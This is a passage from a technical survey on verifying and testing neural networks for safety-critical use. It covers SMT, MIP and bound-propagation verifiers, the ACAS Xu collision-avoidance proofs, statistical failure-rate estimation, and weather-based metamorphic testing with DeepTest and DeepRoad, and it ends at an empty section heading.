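A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula that may include arithmetic can be true. An engineer can write each ReLU in such a formula as a choice between its active and inactive states, but a general solver may then have to try both states for every ReLU.

Reluplex avoids much of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the sum that enters it and one for its output, and allows them to be inconsistent for a while. The procedure is as follows:

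1. Reluplex writes the network as linear equations, adds the limits on the inputs and the condition for a counterexample, and sets every variable to zero.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, the program changes it and adjusts others so that the equations still hold.
3. If a ReLU's output does not match its input, the program changes one of the two. This may push another variable outside its limits, in which case it returns to step 2.
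4. If it has already tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
5. It stops with a counterexample if all the conditions hold, or with a proof if every branch ends in a contradiction.

In the example, let y be the ReLU's output and z = 2y − x the network's output. Reluplex searches for an x with z ≤ −0.1. It might try x = 0.1 and y = 0, which gives z = −0.1, but ReLU(0.1) is 0.1, not 0. Correcting y to 0.1 raises z to 0.1, so x has to rise to 0.3 to bring z back to −0.1, and y is wrong again. The next repairs take x to 0.7 and then to 1.5, which is outside the permitted range. Reluplex eventually splits the problem into two cases. If the ReLU is active, x ≥ 0 and z = x, and if it is inactive, x ≤ 0 and z = −x. In both cases z is at least 0, so the property is proved.

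Reluplex can often avoid a split by deriving tighter limits. Here the equation also gives x = 2y − z. Since y is at least 0 and z is at most −0.1, x must be at least 0.1, so the ReLU is active. But then z equals x, which contradicts z ≤ −0.1, and the proof is complete without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of a network's ReLUs was often enough for the derived limits to settle all the others.

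In one comparison, Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers had up to four hours for each of eight simple questions about two aircraft networks. Two SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, answered none, and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Every question had an input to find, so the comparison measured how fast the solvers could find one rather than how fast they could prove that none exists.

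The approach is still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, combines a similar search with a technique from logic solvers that records which choices led to a contradiction so that the search doesn't repeat them.

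### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use a variable a for the state of each ReLU, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Suppose the sum x entering a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Four inequalities then describe the output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

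If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, and the solver minimizes 2y − x.

Integer solvers usually begin by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This can lower the minimum but never raise it, so if the relaxed minimum satisfies the property, the true minimum does too. In the example, adding the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x gives 2y ≥ x, so the relaxed minimum of 2y − x is 0 and the solver doesn't have to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

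A ReLU needs no such variable if its input stays positive or stays negative throughout the region. Tjeng and colleagues call these ReLUs stable, and their verifier calculates tight limits on ReLU inputs to identify as many of them as possible. In one of their networks, only 312 of the 48,064 ReLUs on average could change state when the pixels changed by up to 0.1. This explains how the method could handle a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. It was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier fail.

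How a network is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. In one comparison, two networks had the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. The first was trained with a method that optimises a provable limit on the error. It had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The second was trained on adversarial images, had 546 unstable ReLUs on average, and took 136 seconds per image. A team that expects to need proofs can therefore make them easier through its choice of training method.

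### Interval bounds and abstract interpretation

A cheaper approach is to calculate the range of every neuron in turn. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and 2·ReLU(x) in [0, 2]. The range of −x is [−1, 1]. Adding the lower and upper ends gives

f(x) is in [−1, 3]

The true range is [0, 1], so the computed range is correct but too wide to prove that f(x) ≥ −0.1. Its lower bound combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −x = −1, which requires x = 1. No input satisfies both conditions, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent.

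Abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs, generalises this idea. A verifier encloses all the inputs in a geometric shape. For each layer, it calculates a new shape that contains every possible output of that layer, then checks whether the last shape lies inside Y. The method is sound because the shapes never leave out a possible output. It is incomplete because they may also include impossible ones, so the last shape may extend outside Y even when the real outputs do not.

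Intervals correspond to boxes, but Gehr and colleagues also used zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that can represent how one quantity varies with another. In the example, for x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and the region between them is a zonotope. Doubling these bounds and subtracting x gives 0 and 1, which is the exact range, so the zonotope proves the property.

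A single zonotope may not be enough to verify a more complicated network. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example in which neither intervals nor one zonotope can prove a true robustness property. The proof succeeds if the verifier keeps two zonotopes after a ReLU instead of merging them into one. Gehr and colleagues' program can do this, but it then has to track more shapes through the network.

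AI2 could analyse convolutional networks of up to 53,000 neurons, which earlier sound methods could not handle. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents one of its successors, DeepZ, which uses approximations designed specifically for neural networks. DeepZ is faster and more precise than AI2, and its results also account for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic.

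NNV3 uses a more flexible shape, the star set. It consists of all points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central point, the v's are directions, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far the points extend in each direction. Because of these inequalities, a star can be cut exactly in two where a ReLU changes state. In the example, one part contains the points with x ≥ 0 and the other those with x ≤ 0, and the outputs of both lie in [0, 1]. Cutting at every unstable ReLU gives the exact set of outputs, but the number of stars can double each time, so NNV3 also offers faster approximate calculations.

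### Linear relaxation and CROWN

Linear relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(x). For the lower line, any s·x with a slope s from 0 to 1 will do. In the example, the ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the lower line gives a lower bound on the output:

f(x) ≥ 2·s·x − x = (2s − 1)·x

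The quality of the bound depends on the slope:

| Slope s | Lower bound on f(x) | Smallest value on [−1, 1] | Proves f(x) ≥ −0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x | −1 | No |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | x | −1 | No |

For a deep network, the verifier works back from the output to the input. At each ReLU, it substitutes the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs. Its minimum over a box is easy to find, because each input takes whichever of its two extreme values makes the function smaller.

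*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method as CROWN. It allows the lines to be chosen separately for each neuron, which gave tighter bounds than an earlier method, Fast-Lin. It also works for activation functions other than the ReLU, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically. In the example, the smallest value of the lower bound is −|2s − 1|. Starting from s = 0, the program calculates that raising the slope by 0.1 would improve this value by 0.2, so it raises the slope. It can stop at s = 0.45, because any slope from 0.45 to 0.55 is good enough for the proof. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice may prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. The optimisation therefore does not have to be perfect, which is a considerable advantage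 because graphics processors can adjust thousands of slopes at once.

The errors from the straight-line approximations can still build up from layer to layer. Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete methods with exact answers on small digit networks. The largest change that these methods could prove a network would withstand was less than half of the true limit, so a network that tolerated changes of 0.1 per pixel might have a proof only for changes below 0.05. This result predates α-CROWN, and the networks were not trained for verification with these methods, but a single relaxation still often returns "unknown".

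### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by dividing the problem when a bound is too loose. It works as follows:

1. The verifier calculates a lower bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property.
2. If not, it looks for a counterexample, and stops if it finds one.
3. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other.
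4. It repeats the process for each part, and has a proof when it has dealt with all of them.

In the example, splitting the input range into two parts by the sign of x is enough. For x from −1 to 0, the ReLU is inactive and f(x) = −x, which lies in [0, 1]. For x from 0 to 1, the ReLU is active and f(x) = x, which also lies in [0, 1].

The choice of bound affects the number of splits. If the verifier uses plain intervals and does not simplify 2x − x to x, the part from 0 to 1 gets the bound [−1, 2] and must be split again. Repeated halving ends with six pieces, the smallest from 0 to 0.0625. In a network with many inputs, a loose bound can multiply the work far more.

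Splitting on a ReLU deep inside a network raises another difficulty. "The sum entering this neuron is positive" does not correspond to a simple range for each input, so the verifier needs another way to use this fact. The method β-CROWN subtracts β times the sum from the lower bound, where β is a number that is zero or positive. This is valid because the sum is positive in this part of the problem, so the subtraction can only lower the bound. In the part of the example with x ≥ 0, it gives

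f(x) = x ≥ x − β·x

With β = 0, the right-hand side can be as low as −1 over the original range from −1 to 1. With β = 1, it is 0 everywhere, which proves the property. The program can adjust β the same way it adjusts the slopes.

Ladner and colleagues describe how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It uses graphics processors to calculate linear bounds, optimises their slopes, and splits where necessary. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values. For smaller networks, it can pass the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver. In 2025 its developers added a step, Clip-and-Verify, that discards parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that this can more than halve the running time on some control problems.

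### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The best-known case study concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

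Each network scores five possible instructions, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The instructions are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even this many tests cannot rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

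They therefore used Reluplex to check ten properties, each for the networks to which it applied:

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
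| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
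| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| Far-away intruder, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The third property shows how a safety requirement can be stated mathematically. "Straight ahead and approaching" means the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of the aircraft's heading, and flying in almost the opposite direction. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. For all these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. Reluplex proved this in an average of about 11 minutes per network.

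Results like this make a persuasive case for proof because an air-safety engineer can understand the property and judge whether it matters, and the proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges. Such properties are easier to write for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs each have a physical meaning, than for a camera-based system, because no simple set of limits on pixel values describes "a pedestrian at dusk".

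The failures were also informative. Reluplex found an input for which the original table would have either declared the aircraft clear of conflict or repeated the earlier "weak left", but one network did neither. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property reflected the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property needed to change rather than the networks.

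None of these proofs establishes that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move after each instruction, which the networks do not describe. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of the flight paths, so that engineers could prove that following the instructions keeps the aircraft apart.

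## The case for estimating how often the model will fail in use

A proof doesn't show how often the model will meet inputs outside the region the proof covers, or how many of those the model will get wrong. Safety targets usually concern how often a system fails. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) notes that designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. Reliability engineers therefore want evidence that gives the probability that the model will fail in use, with a level of confidence.

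This approach also takes account of how much each failure matters. A verifier that finds one misread image reports the property as false, whether a car would meet such an image every day or once in a million years. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level.

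Rob Ashmore, who later co-wrote the verification survey, made a related case for ordinary software in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that quantifying reliability helps engineers demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He adds that quantification won't be practical for all software, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

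### From a safety target to a failure rate

Engineers must first translate a target for the whole vehicle into one for the model inside it. Dong and colleagues do this for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They trace how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to an asset, and add such chains of events to a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that cause a hazard. Engineers then adjust the probabilities of the basic events until the hazard is rare enough. For example, if a collision requires both a misclassification and the failure of an independent sonar check, the sonar fails once in 100 times, and the target for collisions is one in a million, the classifier may fail at most once in 10,000 times. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the vehicle's target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but such records may be hard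 to find.

The failure rate also depends on the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 2% in fog. If 5% of the signs a car passes are in fog, the classifier's failure rate in that car is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures is useful for finding faults, but it would give an estimate of 1.05%, about five times the actual rate.

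### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each test input comes from the operational profile and has the same probability p of causing a failure, whatever happened on the other tests. The probability of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests that a model with a rate of p or worse would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

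(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact number of tests is 29,956. A team could plausibly collect and label that many road-sign photographs.

A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,400 tests. If the team instead retrains the model after a failure, it has a new model and must start counting again. The 95% confidence level describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this model meets its target. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to state how likely they considered each possible failure rate before the tests.

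### The limits of life-testing

Very strict targets are impossible to verify this way in practice. By the same formula, supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli made the same point in 1993 with a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

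They also examined two possible solutions. One is a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's failure rate from how much it improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of fault removal. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

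Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. It helps much less for a car's camera that takes ten images a second. At that rate, one failure per billion hours is one failure per 36 trillion images, and the zero-failure bound requires about 108 trillion test images. A computer that classified 10,000 images a second would take over 340 years to process them, and every image would also need a label.

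Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian route, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an observer holds beliefs about. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a time t0 without failure will survive a further time t with probability

t0 / (t0 + t)

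After 1,000 hours without failure, a model has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have run that long without one.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products are extremely reliable, such as telephone exchanges that were out of service for only minutes a year, but they argue that nobody can know this before long use. One remedy they discuss is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. For instance, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never allowed safety-critical software to be assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target also needed separate protection. Statistical testing of learned models is sensible at this 1-in-10,000 level too, since it is feasible to run 30,000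 tests but not 108 trillion.

### Counting evidence from before the tests

An assessor may have reasons beyond test results to trust a model, such as the record of a similar product or the quality of the development process. Bayesian methods express these reasons as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. It is hard to justify a complete prior of this kind. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce.

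Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to classifiers. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most e = 1 in a million, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most b = 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at e and the other 10% just above b. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

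0.9(1 − e)^n / [0.9(1 − e)^n + 0.1(1 − b)^n]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 7,550 tests, a quarter of the number needed without a prior. But the assessor was already 90% confident before the first test, so a reviewer should mainly ask where that 90% came from.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify a strong prior. If all n products made with a method have been reliable enough, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the expected probability that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

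A single failure can also undo the argument. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Suppose the monitor makes one error and the records show which kind it was. If the assessor cannot rule out that an adequate monitor would practically never make errors of that kind, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of error, such as 10^−15. In one such case, recovery took about ten trillion further classifications, roughly a thousand times the number given by a calculation that ignored the kind of error. Records that omit the kind of error can therefore make a model look safer than it is, even when the assessor uses a conservative method.

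### Weighting small regions by their use

The calculations so far use only the number of tests and failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, also use evidence about local robustness. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

failure rate = sum over all cells of (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (probability of failure within the cell)

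The procedure is as follows:

1. The assessor finds the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. A sample of operational data, which needs no labels, gives the probability of each cell. The method places a smooth bump at each data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Each cell receives a label from the labelled examples in it. If it has none, it receives the label that the model itself returns most often there. A cell with conflicting labels counts as a complete failure.
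4. The assessor runs the model on random inputs in each cell and counts the errors.
5. The formula combines the results, and their uncertainties give an upper bound on the failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues compared the weighted result with the error on an ordinary test set and with an unweighted average over cells:

| Data | Test-set error | Unweighted average | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
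| Points in a square, two classes | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting by the operational profile raised the estimate for the points in a square, because errors cluster at the boundary between the classes, which runs through the area where inputs occur most often. It lowered the estimate for the digits by two-thirds. An average that ignores the operational profile can therefore be too low or too high.

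The upper bounds are less trustworthy. For the square, Zhao and colleagues report a bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Applying their formula to the variance they list gives about 0.9%. Using the variance where the formula requires its square root reproduces the published figure, so either the bound is too low or the column labelled "variance" contains something else.

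Images cause a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues compressed the images into 8 or 16 numbers, tested only the most heavily used cells and gave no upper bound. Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of small regions around operational images, which provides a bound. However, they treat the errors in the estimated profile and in each region's failure rate as negligible, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They applied the method to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. On the ground vehicle, training on adversarial images reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and in their assessment such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

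### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support claims that look more like proofs. Tumlin and colleagues place such methods between exact verification and testing. One of them, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

If a noisy copy produces the winning answer with probability at least q, where q is above one half, the vote has the same winner for every image within a distance

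R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a fraction q of a standard normal distribution lies. The theorem is exact and holds for any classifier, but the assessor has to estimate q from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier returns "stop" for all of 1,000 noisy copies of a stop sign. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, q is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.997, with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69.

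The guarantee covers every alteration within that distance, including one chosen by an attacker. It differs from a proof because there is up to a 5% chance that the samples were misleading and the true radius is smaller. It also applies to the vote rather than to the original classifier, so in service the car would have to classify many noisy copies of each image. A distance of 0.69 is also small, since spreading it evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

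### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use a sample of errors to predict how large the next error is likely to be. The verifier NNV3 includes one for networks that are too large for exact analysis. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then draws a fresh random sample of inputs from the region in question and measures the difference between the two models' outputs for each input. NNV3 adds one of the largest differences as a safety margin around the simpler model's set of outputs. If the enlarged set contains no unacceptable output, the tool reports that the property holds.

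The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn in the same way has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set. NNV3 uses 9,230 sampled inputs per property for this. If the margin were the largest difference in the sample, the zero-failure calculation would require 0.999^n ≤ 0.001, which gives 6,905 inputs. Using the second-largest difference instead requires at least 9,230.

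Tumlin and colleagues tried the method on the object detector TinyYOLO. They picked three of a benchmark's 72 properties at random, each with a perturbation limit of 1/255. NNV3 reported that all three held, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each on a graphics processor. This shows that the method can run on such a network, but three properties are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

Unlike a proof, this guarantee allows up to one in 1,000 random inputs to fall outside the set, and an attacker would look for those inputs. The 99.9% is also not a success rate on the road, because the sample comes from an artificial region and does not reflect how often a car encounters each kind of picture.

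Competition results are not enough to judge how useful the method is, because the scoring rules award points for proofs and counterexamples and have no separate category for a property that holds with high probability. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV came fifth of 13 tools in 2026 and n2v, another verifier from Vanderbilt University, came eighth.

### Objections to the assumptions, and the replies

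The zero-failure bound assumes independent tests. A car that waits at a stop sign for 17 minutes, with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, collects more than 30,000 images that amount to little more than one test. The usual remedy is to count each encounter with a sign once and to draw encounters at random from many journeys. Some dependence may remain, and Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites earlier findings that even small departures from independence can matter greatly. In 2026 they calculated that when an assessor isn't certain of independence, guaranteed confidence first rises with the number of failure-free runs but eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long series of runs without failure may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

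Critics also object that nobody knows the operational profile in advance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect equal amounts of data for each class, however common it is in use. They reply that estimating the profile takes only unlabelled data, which can come from earlier products or simulations, and that engineers can update the estimate in operation. A team can also calculate how much an error in the profile could raise the failure rate. If no kind of input is more than 20 times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 20 times the rate under test conditions. A bound of 1 in 10,000 under test conditions then becomes 1 in 500 in use.

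Wrong labels can hide failures. If reviewers notice only 80% of the model's errors, and the errors they miss are random, the team needs about 37,400 apparently failure-free tests instead of 29,956. The team could estimate the share of errors that reviewers notice by planting known errors among the results. Labels are harder to obtain when the model's decision changes what happens next. If a safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented an accident. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the answer depends on the simulation, and their calculations do not include uncertainty about labels. Zhao and colleagues' method can also miss failures in cells without labelled examples, because it counts a model that is consistently wrong there as correct. They suggest that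 people label such regions once there is a way to detect them.

Finally, the estimate may no longer apply after a significant change in the software or its environment. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between such changes, although some extensions of the method can use evidence from before a change. They also describe how an operator can start with a small fleet of vehicles and enlarge it as failure-free operation accumulates. This provides evidence from real use and limits the early risk, but the first passengers and other road users still face that risk before the evidence exists.

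## The case for testing and proving under realistic operating conditions

A failure rate is informative only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, and the most dangerous conditions may be rare in ordinary test data. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) lists several crashes of self-driving cars. In a fatal crash reported in 2016, the camera of a Tesla on Autopilot did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. At a 2014 competition, a test car crashed in the rain after its sensors missed lane markings, street signs and pedestrians.

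Advocates of realistic testing argue that evidence counts only if it concerns conditions the system will meet, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens. A coverage-guided tool may find a failure on an image that no camera will record, and developers could waste effort fixing that failure. A robustness proof may cover only changes too small to see, whereas haze changes almost every pixel by a lot. If white haze replaces half the light from a scene, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while many robustness proofs cover changes of less than 0.1.

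An engineer needs to know how much haze or blur a model that uses camera images can withstand. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, accept that small changes to the input matter when an attacker might alter the image. They also matter for a network like ACAS Xu, where a small change in an input is a real change in an aircraft's speed or course.

### Metamorphic testing

Software can add fog or snow to existing photographs, so a team doesn't have to wait for the weather. But the tester again lacks a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the model's output for an altered photograph is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the oracle problem.

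The assumption that many fuzzers make, that a mild alteration leaves the answer unchanged, is the simplest case of metamorphic testing. The general method, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, replaces the correct answer with a relation between answers. The tester runs the program on an input, alters the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For a program p, the relation has the form

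p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x

where f alters the input and g describes the expected effect on the output. For a program that calculates sines, one such relation is sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the program returns 0.48 for 0.5 and −0.45 for −0.5, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can establish this without knowing the sine of 0.5. For a steering network, f might add fog and g might leave the angle unchanged.

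*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a relation has to be defined only once and can then be used to check millions of automatically generated tests. It lists Meta, NASA and Google among the method's users. The main weakness is that a model can satisfy the relation by being consistently wrong, as when a classifier reads a stop sign as "yield" in both sunshine and fog.

### DeepTest and DeepRoad

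Tian and colleagues applied the idea to three steering networks that placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Their program, DeepTest, alters road photographs in nine ways. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It shifts, scales, shears or rotates the picture to imitate a different camera angle, blurs it to imitate a poor lens, and adds fog or rain with Adobe Photoshop filters.

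DeepTest uses neuron coverage to choose combinations of these changes. It applies two random changes to a photograph and keeps the result if it activates new neurons, then tries the successful changes again on the same photograph. In one network, 100 original photographs activated 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images with single changes raised this to 75%, but 254 images from the guided search reached 88%.

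A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so Tian and colleagues did not require identical outputs. They counted an altered image as an error if

(human driver's angle − network's angle)² > λ × (network's mean squared error on the original images)

The human steering angle comes from the original photograph, so this version of the method still needs one label per original, though it can reuse that label for every altered copy. The main results use λ = 5, which allows Chauffeur, one of the three networks, to deviate by nearly 14 degrees when the maximum steering angle is 25 degrees.

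With this tolerance, DeepTest found 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from simple changes. The researchers reviewed them and judged 130 to be false alarms because the network's answer was safe. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. The rain errors would number 6,133 with λ = 1 and only 63 with λ = 10. One network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the fog errors. The counts therefore help to identify conditions in which a network performs poorly, but they are not failure rates.

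For the simple changes, the researchers also excluded any setting that raised a network's average error too far, reasoning that the correct angle might have changed. This is reasonable for a picture rotated by 30 degrees, but the rule would also exclude a change in brightness that the network handled badly on most photographs, which is a weakness a tester wants to find.

Tian and colleagues retrained one network with some of the fog and rain images and tested it on others. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did not get worse on the original photographs.

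Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's fog looked like smoke and its rain like lines drawn across the picture, so a failure might be caused by the unrealistic image. Such filters could not simulate snow, because it changes the road and the trees in different ways. DeepRoad uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training continues until the second network can hardly distinguish the two. The program compresses a sunny picture into numbers that describe its content, then builds a snowy picture from the same numbers. It is trained on separate collections of sunny and snowy pictures, so it doesn't need photographs of the same road in both conditions.

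The researchers took 1,000 snow frames and 1,000 rain frames from YouTube videos, and used the trained program to convert Udacity's sunny driving footage. They then counted the frames on which a network's steering angle changed by more than a set limit:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
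| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur both ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's competition, yet Rwightman was the most consistent in both kinds of weather. A buyer who relied on the competition results would have chosen a network that performed badly in snow, which is a good argument for testing in the conditions of use. Autumn's figures need some caution. Its count for rain is the same at both limits, so every counted angle was off by more than 40 degrees. Autumn works from the apparent motion between frames, and DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so the conversion itself may have caused errors.

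### What has succeeded them

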